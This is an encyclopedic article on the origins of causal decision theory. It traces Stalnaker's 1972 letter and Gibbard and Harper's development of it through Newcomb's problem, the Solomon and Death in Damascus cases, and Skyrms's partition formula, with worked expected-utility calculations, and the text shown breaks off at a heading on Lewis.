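# Allan Gibbard and the Origins of Causal Decision Theory

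## Newcomb's problem and Stalnaker's letter, 1965 to 1972

According to causal decision theory, a philosophical theory of rational choice, an agent should weigh what each available act would cause and disregard what the act is merely evidence for. Under the rival view, evidential decision theory, the agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things stand. The two theories recommend the same act in most everyday choices, but they differ when an act is a sign of something good or bad that it does nothing to cause.

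Robert Stalnaker, an American philosopher of logic and language, proposed the first formula for causal decision theory in a letter of May 1972 to David Lewis, a philosopher at Princeton. Allan Gibbard, known to economists for a theorem about the manipulation of voting systems and to philosophers for his work on ethics, developed the proposal with William Harper in a paper published in 1978. Gibbard's contribution therefore depends partly on how much of the theory was already in Stalnaker's letter. The letter drew on two separate discussions, one about a puzzle of choice and the other about the meaning of "if".

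### Credence, expected utility and Jeffrey's theory

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, a number from 0 to 1. Stalnaker (1970), in *Probability and Conditionals*, tied the number to betting: someone with credence r in a proposition should be willing to bet on it at odds of r to 1 − r, and at nothing less favourable. A credence of 0.75 thus goes with risking up to three dollars to win one. The conditional probability P(S | A) is the credence in S given A:

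P(S | A) = P(A & S) / P(A), provided P(A) is above zero.

In betting terms it fixes the fair odds for a bet on S that lapses if A turns out false.

Conditional probabilities reflect evidence, and one event can be evidence for another without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. If the coin lands heads, heads becomes more probable on the next toss, though the first toss has no influence on the second. The entry also describes a student who argues that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. He ignores that studying changes his chance of passing. Expected utility accounts for this by averaging the values of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act. Suppose passing is worth 100, the effort of studying subtracts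 10, and studying raises the chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.8. Then the expected utility of studying is 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, and that of not studying is 30.

That leaves open what "how probable it is if the agent performs the act" means. Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), took it to be the conditional probability. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be a partition, a set of propositions of which exactly one is true, and let u measure how good an outcome is. Jeffrey's theory then ranks acts by

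V(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) · u(A & Sᵢ).

This is evidential expected utility. In *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, Lewis explained the intuition behind it by asking how you would like to find out that A holds. V(A) measures how welcome that news would be, and since agents can make the news by acting, they should make the news they would like best. The formula doesn't mention causes, but it still works for the student, since studying is good news about the exam precisely because it helps bring about a pass.

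### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which the omission matters, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent knows that a transparent box holds $1,000 and that an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. The agent also knows that a very reliable predictor has already forecast this choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

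| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick wrote only that the prediction would almost certainly be right. Put the predictor's accuracy at 99% and let value go by dollars. Then

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

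An agent who maximises V takes one box, which has a far higher V than taking two. But in either column of the table, taking two boxes pays $1,000 more. The predictor has already acted, so nothing the agent does now will change what is in the boxes. Decision theorists say that taking two boxes dominates taking one, meaning that it is better in every state. Dominance reasoning failed in the student's case because studying affects whether he passes. Here the choice doesn't affect the state, so that reason for ignoring dominance doesn't apply.

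According to the *Preface to this edition* (2016) in the reissue of *Rational Decision and Causality*, most philosophers in 1969 knew decision theory in Jeffrey's form, and Nozick presented the problem as a conflict between that theory and the principle of dominance. The case for taking one box is intuitive, since people who do so nearly always leave with $1 million, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. The case for taking both is that, whatever the opaque box contains, a person gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking only the opaque one.

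Newcomb's problem arises even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. Lewis later worked out how strong the correlation has to be. Suppose an agent can take a small good worth g, and may also suffer an evil of size e over which the agent has no control. Declining the good has the higher V whenever the evil is more probable given taking the good than given declining it, by a difference of more than g/e. In Newcomb's problem the small good is the $1,000 and the evil is missing the million, so g/e is one in a thousand. The difference is exactly that when the predictor is right 50.05% of the time, and one-boxing has the higher V if the predictor is any more accurate.

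### Stalnaker's conditional and Lewis's proof

The other discussion behind the letter was about conditionals, statements of the form "if A were the case, S would be". In 1968 Stalnaker published an account of when a conditional is true. Philosophers describe the ways things could be as possible worlds, some more like the actual world than others. On Stalnaker's account, the conditional is true if S holds in the nearest world where A holds, that is, the one that differs least from the actual world. (If A holds in no possible world, the conditional counts as true by default.) Stalnaker wrote the conditional as A > S. The formulas below use the later symbol, A □→ S, which is now usual for counterfactuals.

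How confident should someone be in such a conditional? Stalnaker's recipe for deciding whether to believe one was to add the antecedent hypothetically to one's stock of beliefs, adjust the rest as far as consistency requires, and see whether the consequent comes out true. That sounds very much like finding the probability of S given A, and in *Probability and Conditionals* Stalnaker made the equation the leading idea of a formal system:

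P(A □→ S) = P(S | A).

Philosophers could not agree on the logic of conditionals, but probability theory was a settled branch of mathematics, so the equation offered a way to use probability theory to settle disputes about conditionals. Stalnaker also found that the equation would validate the same principles about conditionals as the possible-worlds account.

Lewis proved that the equation cannot hold in general. The proof is short. Suppose it holds for every probability function, whatever the agent's evidence. Then it must still hold after the agent learns S, and after the agent learns that S is false. Once S is certain, the probability of S given A is 1, so the conditional has probability 1. Once S is certainly false, the probability of S given A is 0, and the conditional has probability 0. Averaging over the two cases gives

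P(A □→ S) = 1 × P(S) + 0 × P(not S) = P(S).

By the original equation, the left-hand side is also P(S | A). So P(S | A) = P(S), which means that A is never evidence for or against S, provided A leaves both S and its negation possible. Lewis gave a fair die as a counterexample. Let A be that an even number comes up and S that a six comes up. Then P(S | A) is 1/3, but P(S) is 1/6. The equation holds only in a language that cannot describe three mutually exclusive possibilities, such as three faces of a die. Lewis called such a language trivial.

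This was a decisive objection to Stalnaker's theory of probability, but it did not affect his account of when conditionals are true. It showed that P(A □→ S) and P(S | A) are different quantities, which raised the question of what the probability of a conditional might be useful for, if it was not the conditional probability.

### The letter of 21 May 1972

Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, answered that it is good for deliberation. The letter, little more than a page in print, opens with the technical remark that the probabilities of all the conditionals with a given antecedent form a probability distribution of their own, "excepting the absurd case" in which the antecedent is impossible. (Lewis later developed this way of revising credences under the name of imaging.) The proposal that follows depends on this result. At each possible world there is one nearest world where the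 agent performs the act A, and exactly one member of a partition S₁, …, Sₙ is true there. So exactly one of the conditionals A □→ S₁, …, A □→ Sₙ is true, and the agent's credences in them add up to 1, which lets them serve as weights in an average.

Stalnaker then put them to that use. With S₁, …, Sₙ as the possible outcomes of an act A, expected utility should be

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ Sᵢ) · u(Sᵢ).

This is the first formula for causal expected utility. It differs from Jeffrey's in its weights and, less importantly, in applying u to Sᵢ alone, so each Sᵢ has to describe everything the agent cares about, including any benefits or drawbacks of the act itself. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, treats Stalnaker's propositions as states of the world where later writers use outcomes, and points out that the difference doesn't matter if an outcome is just an act together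 with a state. The substantial assumption, which Gallow calls counterfactual determinacy, is that for every available act there is a definite outcome that would follow, which Stalnaker's single nearest world provides.

Stalnaker justified these weights by saying that deliberation compares what will happen if I do one thing with what would happen if I did something else instead. When P(S | A) is higher than P(S), the agent regards A as evidence for S, but may not regard it as a cause of S. If the agent wants S but A is only evidence for it, Stalnaker wrote, "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" for doing A. An agent who acted for that reason would be changing the evidence while knowing that the facts stay the same. Lewis reused the ostrich image in print nine years later to criticize agents who turn down a harmless good to avoid learning something unpleasant.

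Stalnaker had only just come across Nozick's essay, and applied the formula to it at once. The letter has no arithmetic, but the arithmetic is easy to supply. Let m be the agent's credence that the million is in the opaque box. The choice does not affect what is in the box, so the agent's credence that the million would be there is m on the supposition of taking one box, and m again on the supposition of taking two. Then

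U(one box) = m × $1,000,000

U(two boxes) = m × $1,001,000 + (1 − m) × $1,000 = m × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Taking both boxes has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than taking one, whatever the value of m. If the agent thinks the million is as likely to be there as not, the expected payoffs are $501,000 and $500,000. As the agent becomes more confident of taking both boxes, m falls and both figures fall with it, but the difference remains $1,000. Stalnaker's first reaction to the puzzle had been that, assuming no backwards causation, the only rational choice is the dominating act, and that this seemed to count against maximising expected utility. The new weights remove the conflict, so the principle of expected utility can be "universally applicable". Stalnaker's principle recommends taking both boxes and still gives the student in the exam case the right advice, but the letter contains no argument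 to persuade someone whose intuition favours one box.

The proposal keeps conditional probability as the right tool for revising beliefs on new evidence, including evidence about one's own acts. An agent who has taken both boxes should bet that the million is not there, because taking both is excellent evidence that the predictor foresaw it. With a 99% predictor, the agent's credence in the million should now be 0.01, which makes 99 to 1 fair odds against. Had the agent taken one box, it would have been rational to bet that the million was there. Stalnaker denied that this gives the agent any cause for regret, since the other choice would have changed the fair odds but not the contents of the box.

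Newcomb's problem is an extreme case, in which all the correlation is evidential and none of it is causal. Stalnaker's last topic was the cases in between. An act and an outcome may be linked both causally and evidentially, and the two links may reinforce or oppose each other. They may even cancel out, so that the act is no evidence for an outcome the agent believes it promotes. The agent may also not know which kind of link there is. Stalnaker imagined a man deciding whether to smoke who gives equal credence to two explanations of the correlation between smoking and cancer. One is that smoking causes cancer. The other is that a genetic disposition to cancer goes along with a genetic tendency to the nervous temperament that inclines people to smoke. The man has no independent way of finding out whether he has that temperament.

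Some invented figures illustrate the formula. Suppose that on either explanation 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers get cancer, and that the man thinks the two explanations equally likely and himself as likely to smoke as not. The conditional probabilities are then 0.20 and 0.05, a difference of 15 points. If smoking is the cause, those are also the probabilities that he would get cancer if he smoked and if he didn't. If the gene is the cause, his risk is 12.5% whatever he does. Averaging the two explanations, he should give credence 0.1625 to "if I were to smoke, I would get cancer" and 0.0875 to "if I were not to smoke, I would get cancer". The difference is 7.5 points, half the difference between the conditional probabilities, because he thinks there is an even chance that the correlation is causal.

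If cancer is ten times as bad as smoking is pleasant, V is −1 for smoking and −0.5 for abstaining, while U is −0.625 and −0.875. The man therefore abstains if he goes by V and smokes if he goes by U. If cancer is twenty times as bad as smoking is pleasant, both measures favour abstaining. So causal decision theory can still favour abstaining for someone who takes the genetic hypothesis seriously. Under the theory, he discounts the statistics only to the extent that he doubts they reflect smoking causing cancer.

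### Gibbard's recollection of the occasion

The letter does not mention Lewis's proof, and the evidence connecting the two comes partly from Gibbard's memory. In an interview recorded in October 2015 and printed in Adler and Weymark's *Allan Gibbard* (2021), Gibbard described a symposium attended by Harper, Lewis and Stalnaker. Lewis showed there that the probability of a conditional equals the conditional probability only in trivial cases. The statistician R. A. Fisher had raised the possibility that smoking does not cause cancer and that the two have a common cause. Stalnaker replied to Lewis by supposing that Fisher had been right and that the common cause was a gene. Taking up smoking would then be evidence of future cancer without causing it.

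This is second-hand testimony, given more than forty years after the event. Gibbard acknowledged that he was not at the symposium and had heard the story from Harper, and he did not date it. The example he remembered is also simpler than the one in the letter, which does not name Fisher and has a smoker who is undecided between the genetic explanation and the causal one. Gibbard's account of the exchange does not include Newcomb's problem, which Stalnaker discussed at some length in the letter. Gibbard may have been describing a different occasion, or the story may have become simpler as it passed from Harper to him.

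The documents support him on the main point. In *Probability and Conditionals*, which the journal received in May 1968, Stalnaker equated the two probabilities. In May 1972 he wrote to Lewis about why they differ and which of them matters for choice. Lewis's proof is the obvious candidate for what changed his mind, even though Lewis did not publish it until 1976. Stalnaker would have had to learn of it in conversation or from a manuscript, which could have happened at a symposium.

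The letter remained unpublished even longer, until it appeared in *Ifs*, a collection that Harper and Stalnaker edited with Glenn Pearce. The book has a copyright date of 1980, though philosophers often cite it as 1981. By then most readers who knew the proposal had read about it in Gibbard and Harper's paper.

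## What Gibbard and Harper built on the letter, 1976 to 1981

Gibbard and Harper presented a short version of their work at a congress in London, Ontario, in August 1975. In January 1976 a research centre at Northwestern University issued the full draft, *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, as a discussion paper. The paper came out in an edited volume in 1978, and Harper and his co-editors then included it in *Ifs*, the book in which Stalnaker's letter finally appeared.

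Gibbard later thought that the paper had given Stalnaker too little credit. In the 2015 interview with Adler and Weymark, he said that the idea he and Harper were developing was mostly Stalnaker's, and that "we buried this acknowledgment too far in the footnotes". The two had thought they were writing about a proposal in Jeffrey's 1965 book, and explained Stalnaker's unpublished formula as background. The bibliography of the 1978 version fits this account, since it lists two of Stalnaker's publications on the logic of conditionals but not the letter.

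Gibbard added that the last reprinting corrected this by opening with something like a statement that the paper develops a proposal of Stalnaker's. The published interview identifies that reprinting as the one in *Ifs*. But the abstract of *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981), as the *Ifs* version is usually cited, has the same first sentence as the 1978 abstract, "We begin with a rough theory of rational decision-making", and does not mention Stalnaker. The correction may be in a note, or Gibbard may have meant a later reprint. Cambridge University Press published *Counterfactuals and two kinds of expected utility* (1988) in an anthology, and Adler and Weymark, who edited the interview, supplied its bibliographic details.

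### Value and utility

Gibbard and Harper compared Jeffrey's formula with Stalnaker's. Both average the desirabilities of fully described outcomes, and they differ only in the weights. Jeffrey's formula weights by conditional probabilities and gives V, which Gibbard and Harper called "value". Stalnaker's weights by the probabilities of counterfactuals and gives U, which they called "utility". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, V indicates "news-value or auspiciousness" and U indicates efficacy in attaining goals. Gibbard and Harper argued that U is the genuine expected utility.

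The weights in U add up to 1 only under counterfactual determinacy, which requires that for each act some particular counterfactual A □→ O be true. Gibbard and Harper relied on a closely related principle of logic called conditional excluded middle:

(A □→ S) or (A □→ not-S).

Gallow points out that the two assumptions are equivalent on a classical account of truth. They differ if a disjunction can be true while it is indeterminate which half is true. Someone might hold, for instance, that an untossed coin would have landed either heads or tails, but that there is no fact about which. That person accepts conditional excluded middle but rejects counterfactual determinacy, and so can't use the formula for U as it stands. Lewis later disagreed with Gibbard and Harper about whether there are such facts about coins.

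### Two kinds of independence

Gibbard and Harper also used counterfactuals to define when a state of the world is causally independent of a choice. Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, gives their definition. A state S is causally independent of the choice between A and B if and only if

(A □→ S) ↔ (B □→ S).

In other words, S would hold if the agent did A exactly when it would hold if the agent did B. The definition concerns the choice between the acts, so S can meet it even if each act would cause S. For example, if two roads both lead home, either one would get a driver there, so his choice of road makes no difference to whether he arrives.

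A state S is probabilistically independent of the choice between acts A and B if P(S | A) = P(S | B), so that neither act is better evidence for S than the other. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are causally but not probabilistically independent of the choice.

The distinction bears on how to read an older theory. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage weighted the possible results of an act by the plain probabilities of the states:

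Σ P(Sᵢ) · u(A & Sᵢ).

The formula makes sense only if the states are independent of the acts. If the student in the exam case applied it with passing and failing as the states, the student would conclude that there was no point in studying. Gibbard said in the interview that he had asked various decision theorists which kind of independence Savage meant, and that they split about evenly. He was inclined to think that Savage must have meant causal independence, which would make Savage a causal decision theorist before the theory had a name.

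The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* treats this question as the dividing line between the two theories. If the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, then P(S | A) = P(S), and Savage's formula gives V. Suppose instead that the agent is certain that S is causally independent of the choice between any two available acts. Whichever act B the agent does, S is true exactly when B □→ S is true, and hence, by causal independence, exactly when A □→ S is true. So P(A □→ S) = P(S), and Savage's formula gives U.

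Dominance reasoning also has a causal and a probabilistic version. Suppose act A is better than act B in every state. If the states are causally independent of the choice, the calculation of U gives each state the same weight for both acts, so A has the higher U. If the states are probabilistically independent of the choice, A has the higher V for the same reason. Nozick had presented Newcomb's problem as a conflict between dominance and expected utility. On Gibbard and Harper's analysis, dominance over causally independent states conflicts with V in that problem but agrees with U.

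### King Solomon

In one of the paper's examples, King Solomon wants to sleep with another man's wife. He knows that kings without charisma often do this and often lose their thrones, and that charismatic kings seldom do either. The affair would not itself cause a revolt. Both tendencies depend on how charismatic a king is, which he cannot change.

These figures are illustrative. Solomon thinks he is equally likely to have or lack charisma. Among kings without charisma, 80% would have the affair and 50% face a successful revolt. Among charismatic kings, 20% would have the affair and 10% face a successful revolt. The affair is worth 10 to him and losing the throne is worth −100, and he cares about nothing else.

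If he has the affair, the probability that he lacks charisma rises to 0.8, and the probability of a revolt is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. If he abstains, the corresponding figure is 0.18. So

V(affair) = 10 − 42 = −32

V(abstain) = −18.

For U, the weights are his credences about what would happen if he did each thing. Since the affair makes no difference to his charisma or to the chance of a revolt, he should give a revolt the same credence on either supposition, 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30. Then

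U(affair) = 10 − 30 = −20

U(abstain) = −30.

Abstaining has the higher V, by 14, and the affair has the higher U, by 10. If Solomon abstained to keep his throne, he would be avoiding a symptom of low charisma without changing how much charisma he has.

Gibbard mentioned a historical parallel in the interview. Some people say that Calvinists gave up earthly pleasures because a godly life was a sign that God had already chosen them for heaven, which would make them maximisers of V. Gibbard's sister, a historian of the period, told him that the elect cared about godliness for its own sake, so on her account they were maximising U.

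### When V and U agree

Gibbard and Harper proved a theorem that explains when V and U must agree. It relies on two principles about counterfactuals, conditional excluded middle and modus ponens (A and A □→ S together imply S).

Suppose the agent does A. If A □→ S is true, then S is true, by modus ponens. If A □→ S is false, then A □→ not-S is true, by conditional excluded middle, and so S is false. Once A is done, then, A □→ S and S are either both true or both false. It follows that "A and (A □→ S)" is true in exactly the same cases as "A and S", so the two have the same probability. Dividing by P(A) gives

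P(A □→ S | A) = P(S | A).

Suppose that A □→ S is probabilistically independent of A, which means that learning that A is done would not change the agent's credence in A □→ S. Then P(A □→ S) = P(A □→ S | A) = P(S | A). If this holds for every outcome of A, the weights in the two formulas are the same, so U(A) = V(A).

The exam case meets the condition if the student's decision to study is not evidence of how much studying would help him. His credence in "if I were to study, I would pass" is then 0.8 whether or not he learns that he will study. But if able students are also the ones who study, his studying is a sign of ability as well as a cause of passing, so the value of studying is higher under V than under U.

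The condition fails in Newcomb's problem. Let A be taking one box and M the proposition that the million is in the opaque box. The contents are already settled, so A □→ M is true exactly when M is. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent is equally likely to take one box or two. The agent's credence in M is then 0.5, and learning A raises it to 0.99. The credence in A □→ M rises by the same amount. The choice is therefore strong evidence about which counterfactuals are true, although it has no effect on what is in the box.

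Defenders of V sometimes answer the Solomon case by arguing that charisma may affect what Solomon does only by affecting how strongly he is tempted. If he already knows how tempted he is, going ahead with the affair tells him nothing more about his charisma, and V agrees with U. A commenter in the online discussion *Does Evidential Decision Theory really fail Solomon's Problem?* calls this the tickle theory and suspects that it makes evidential decision theory much the same as causal decision theory, so that both recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. That would follow only if the agent can introspect everything the predictor relied on. If the predictor used a brain scan that reveals more than the agent can notice, the choice is still evidence about what is in the box.

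One-boxers also complained that people who maximise U in Newcomb's problem end up poor. Gibbard and Harper replied that if a good predictor pays people for predicted irrationality, irrational people will do well. Lewis quoted the reply with approval in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) and described his own decision theory as theirs "or something similar".

### Learning what one has done

In *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Fusco used the first half of the theorem to raise a problem for causal decision theorists and for one of their critics, Andy Egan, who published a set of counterexamples to the theory in 2007. In one of them, Mary is deciding whether to shoot a dictator. She would like to hit him, but she would rather not shoot at all than miss. A certain brain lesion makes people murderous and also ruins their aim. Mary thinks she probably doesn't have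 it, so she is confident that if she were to shoot, she would hit. But shooting would be evidence that she has the lesion. Egan thinks she should not shoot. In his view, agents should anticipate what they will learn from acting and weight each outcome by P(A □→ S | A), their credence in the counterfactual given that they do the act.

By Gibbard and Harper's theorem, P(A □→ S | A) equals P(S | A), so Egan's rule amounts to maximising V. This is awkward for Egan, who accepts that an agent should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Fusco also proved that the result still holds if the counterfactuals are about chances ("if I were to shoot, the chance of a hit would be 0.3"), so it doesn't require a fact about how every untossed coin would have landed.

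Fusco thought the result was awkward for causal decision theorists too. People who expect to be better informed later should usually rely on the beliefs they expect to have then, and an agent can expect to know later which act she has done. If she relies on those later credences, she maximises V. Fusco's tentative solution is to deny that people should revise their credences in chance counterfactuals in the ordinary way, by conditioning on what they learn. Instead, after the act, an agent's credence in S should equal the chance she had expected the act to give S.

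That proposal has an odd consequence in Newcomb's problem. The million is either there or not, so its chance of being there is already 1 or 0. An agent who was undecided beforehand and then took both boxes would have to keep thinking that the million is as likely as not to be there. Stalnaker's advice in the letter was better. He said that an agent who has taken both boxes should bet that the million is missing.

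Causal decision theorists can answer the argument without changing their account of how people learn. The table gives U for both of Solomon's options, first with his present credences and then with the credences he would have after learning which option he takes.

| What Solomon knows | Credence in a revolt | U(affair) | U(abstain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has not yet chosen | 0.30 | −20 | −30 |
| He has the affair | 0.42 | −32 | −42 |
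| He abstains | 0.18 | −8 | −18 |

The affair is 10 better in every row. V ranks abstaining higher because it takes the affair's value, −32, from the second row and abstaining's value, −18, from the third. Once Solomon learns which act he has done, V and U agree about that act, but learning this doesn't change which act has the higher U, so he has no reason to expect that his better-informed self will disagree with his choice.

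Mary can't give this answer. Suppose that a hit is worth 10, a miss −10 and not shooting 0. Her credence in "if I were to shoot, I would hit" is now 0.8, but it would be 0.3 if she learned that she was going to shoot. U(shoot) is 6 now and would then be −4, while not shooting stays at 0, so the information would reverse the ranking. The collapse lemma therefore shows that Egan's own rule fails, but causal decision theorists are still left with choices that look wrong as soon as the agent makes them.

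### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper had already published such a case in 1978, taken from Somerset Maugham's play *Sheppey*. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells the man he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

In Gibbard and Harper's version, Death works from an appointment book made up weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if the book correctly states where he will be. He knows all this, so he would take being in either city as strong evidence that his appointment is there.

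Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let d be his credence that the book says Damascus. Then U(Aleppo) = d and U(Damascus) = 1 − d. If d is 0.6, he should go to Aleppo. But as he becomes confident that he will go there, he acquires evidence that the appointment is in Aleppo. If the predictions are 99% reliable, d falls to 0.01 by the time he is sure of going, and U(Damascus) is then 0.99. If he changes his mind, the same thing happens in reverse. V, by contrast, stays at 0.01 for each city, so an agent who maximises V is indifferent between them, or stays where he is to save the cost of travel.

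Gibbard and Harper thought the man's deliberation was unstable in this case, but they did not take the case as a reason to give up U. One can argue in their defence that the instability is in the man's situation, since deciding to go to a city undermines any reason he finds for going there. That explains why U keeps changing but doesn't settle which city he should choose, and philosophers have argued about such cases ever since.

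Gibbard and Harper may have added the example, their best-known difficulty for the theory, after they first circulated the theory. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (1986) locates the example in section 11 of the 1978 paper, but the web page *Death in Damascus*, which reproduces the passage, reports that the draft available online does not discuss it. No other evidence confirms that report.

### Counterfactuals that run backwards

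The argument for taking both boxes assumes that the agent's choice would make no difference to whether the million is there. But someone facing the boxes might well say, "If I were to take just one, the predictor would have foreseen it, and the million would be there." Philosophers call this a backtracking counterfactual, because it goes from a supposition about the present to a conclusion about the past. People use them all the time. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man, strict about getting eight hours' sleep, who got up at eight and can truly say that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten.

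If the formula for U uses the agent's credences in backtracking counterfactuals, the causal calculation becomes the evidential one, and U favours taking one box, as V does. The year Gibbard and Harper's paper was published, *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's paradox* (Hunter and Richter, 1978) challenged its claims about the truth and probability of these counterfactuals. *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem* (Horgan, 1981) defended taking one box.

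Dorst revived the objection in a stronger form, arguing that backtracking follows from the predictor's reliability. An agent who is confident that the predictor is right in the actual world can hardly believe that it is wrong in many of the most similar possible worlds. So, Dorst argued, the predictor must be right in nearly all the nearby worlds, including the nearest one where the agent takes one box and the nearest one where the agent takes two. The box contains the million in the first of these worlds but not in the second, so its contents are not causally independent of the choice by Gibbard and Harper's own definition.

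The usual reply is that the theory needs counterfactuals that hold the past fixed. To evaluate "if I were to take one box", one keeps everything as it was until about the time of the choice and changes the act. If the agent in fact takes both boxes and the predictor foresaw it, the nearest world where the agent takes one box is a world where the predictor made a mistake. This is compatible with the predictor never being wrong in the actual world. Holding the past fixed also answers Dorst's argument, because worlds that share the actual past and differ in the act are not a fair sample of how such games turn out. *Two-boxing is irrational* allows that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate this reading, and argues for one box on other grounds. Lewis gave a reason to think this reading is more than a stipulation. In "Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow", which was still unpublished when Hunter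 and Richter cited it, he argued that people ordinarily hold the past fixed when they evaluate counterfactuals, and that backtracking needs a special context.

Dorst also argues directly against the definition of causal independence. Suppose I can go to the zoo today or never. If I went, it would have been true a year ago that I was one year away from going, and if I didn't go, it wouldn't have been. So this fact about last year depends counterfactually on my choice, but my choice surely doesn't cause it. The example shows that the definition is too simple. It weakens the treatment of Newcomb's problem less, because the fact about last year is partly a fact about today, while a fact about the contents of a box is not.

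Holding the past fixed creates another difficulty if the laws of nature are deterministic. In an example due to Cian Dorr and discussed by Wolfgang Schwarz, Frank has devoted his life to defending a deterministic system of laws, which is in fact true. He is wondering whether to give $1,000 to charity, and is fairly sure that he won't. The actual past and laws together rule out his doing anything other than what he does. So if he won't give the money, then on Lewis's account, had he given it, those laws would have been false and his life's work a mistake. Frank would hate that, so by Gibbard and Harper's formula he should keep his money. But giving to charity would not cause the laws of nature to be different. Howard Sobel avoided the problem by counting only what the act would cause and what is the case anyway.

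## Partitions and imaging: Skyrms, Lewis and Sobel, 1978 to 1994

Gibbard and Harper's formula needs a definite fact about what each act would lead to, and where chance is involved there may be no such fact. Gallow gives a simple case. You can pay $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so you are certain to lose either $99 or $100. Suppose also that the bookmaker tosses the coin only if you bet. (If the toss goes ahead anyway, it is natural to think that you would have won if the coin in fact lands heads.)

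Many philosophers deny that there is a fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. On their view it is not true that you would lose $99, and it is not true that you would lose $100. If you agree with them, you should give both counterfactuals credence 0, and then

U(bet) = 0 × (−$99) + 0 × (−$100) = $0.

Declining also scores $0, so the formula permits you to throw away about $100.

Besides producing a mistaken tie, the formula can change its ranking of acts when we move the zero on the scale of value. That zero is arbitrary, so moving it should not change which act is best. Suppose you have $500 and measure outcomes by your total wealth. Declining then scores $500 and the bet still scores $0. If you instead measure outcomes by your wealth minus a target of $1,000, declining scores −$500 and the bet still scores $0, so the formula ranks betting higher. An ordinary average avoids this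 problem because its weights add up to 1, so moving the zero shifts every option's score equally.

Someone who accepts counterfactual determinacy can keep the formula. If there is an unknown fact about how the coin would land, each counterfactual should get credence 0.5, and the formula correctly values the bet at −$99.50. Skyrms, Lewis and Sobel each wanted a theory that did not require such facts to exist.

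### Skyrms's two averages

Brian Skyrms, a philosopher of science, published a version in 1980 that separates what the agent can influence from what the agent can't. Let each Kᵢ be a full specification of the factors outside the agent's influence, and each Cⱼ a specification of factors the agent may influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Skyrms's formula, which he called the K-expectation of an act:

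U(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) Σⱼ P(Cⱼ | Kᵢ & A) · u(Cⱼ & Kᵢ & A).

The inner sum is the act's expected utility if the outside factors are as Kᵢ specifies. The outer sum averages these values, weighted by the agent's present credences in the Kᵢ. Since those credences are not conditional on the act, the act's score does not rise merely because the act is evidence of favorable factors it does not influence.

In the coin case, the relevant outside factor is that the coin is fair, which you know. Given that factor and the bet, your credence is 0.5 that you will lose $99 and 0.5 that you will lose $100, so the K-expectation is −$99.50. The calculation uses no counterfactual about the toss.

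The choice of partition matters a great deal, as Stalnaker's undecided smoker shows. To fit the genetic hypothesis to the earlier figures, in which 20% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers get cancer, suppose that it says half of all people carry the gene, that 25% of carriers get cancer and nobody else does, and that 80% of smokers but only 20% of non-smokers are carriers. The smoker should then distinguish three possibilities:

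| Factors outside his influence | Credence | Risk if he smokes | Risk if he abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking causes cancer | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| The gene causes it, and he has the gene | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The gene causes it, and he lacks the gene | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging gives a risk of 0.1625 if he smokes and 0.0875 if he abstains, the same figures as Stalnaker's formula. But if he combined the last two rows into one cell, "the gene causes it", smoking would be evidence within that cell that he has the gene, and the risks there would be 0.20 if he smokes and 0.05 if he abstains. His averages would then be the same as these risks, which are the conditional probabilities, and he would be maximising V.

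The first row of the table is a hypothesis about what causes what, rather than a particular fact about the smoker, such as having a gene. Lewis thought that Skyrms's "factors" had to include such hypotheses. On a narrow reading, the factors are things like lesions and genes, and an agent may be unsure which of these are outside his influence. On a broad reading, each Kᵢ also specifies which of them he can influence, in what direction and how much. Lewis thought Skyrms must have intended the broad reading, because Skyrms himself noted that an agent can't influence the extent of his own influence. Lewis added that the difference can matter, since uncertainty about what depends on one's acts may come partly from uncertainty about the laws of nature.

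Skyrms worked this way because of the "ambiguity of subjunctive conditionals", which can be read as backtracking or as holding the past fixed. He preferred to make the causal assumptions explicit in the partition, but he did not reject counterfactuals altogether. As Gallow explains, Skyrms proposed that the probability of "if I did A, S would happen" is the chance the agent expects S to have, given A and the factors outside the agent's influence. On that analysis, "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" has probability 0.5, and Gibbard and Harper's formula gives −$99.50. The coin bet is therefore a counterexample to their formula only on some accounts of what the counterfactuals mean.

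### Lewis's dependency hypotheses

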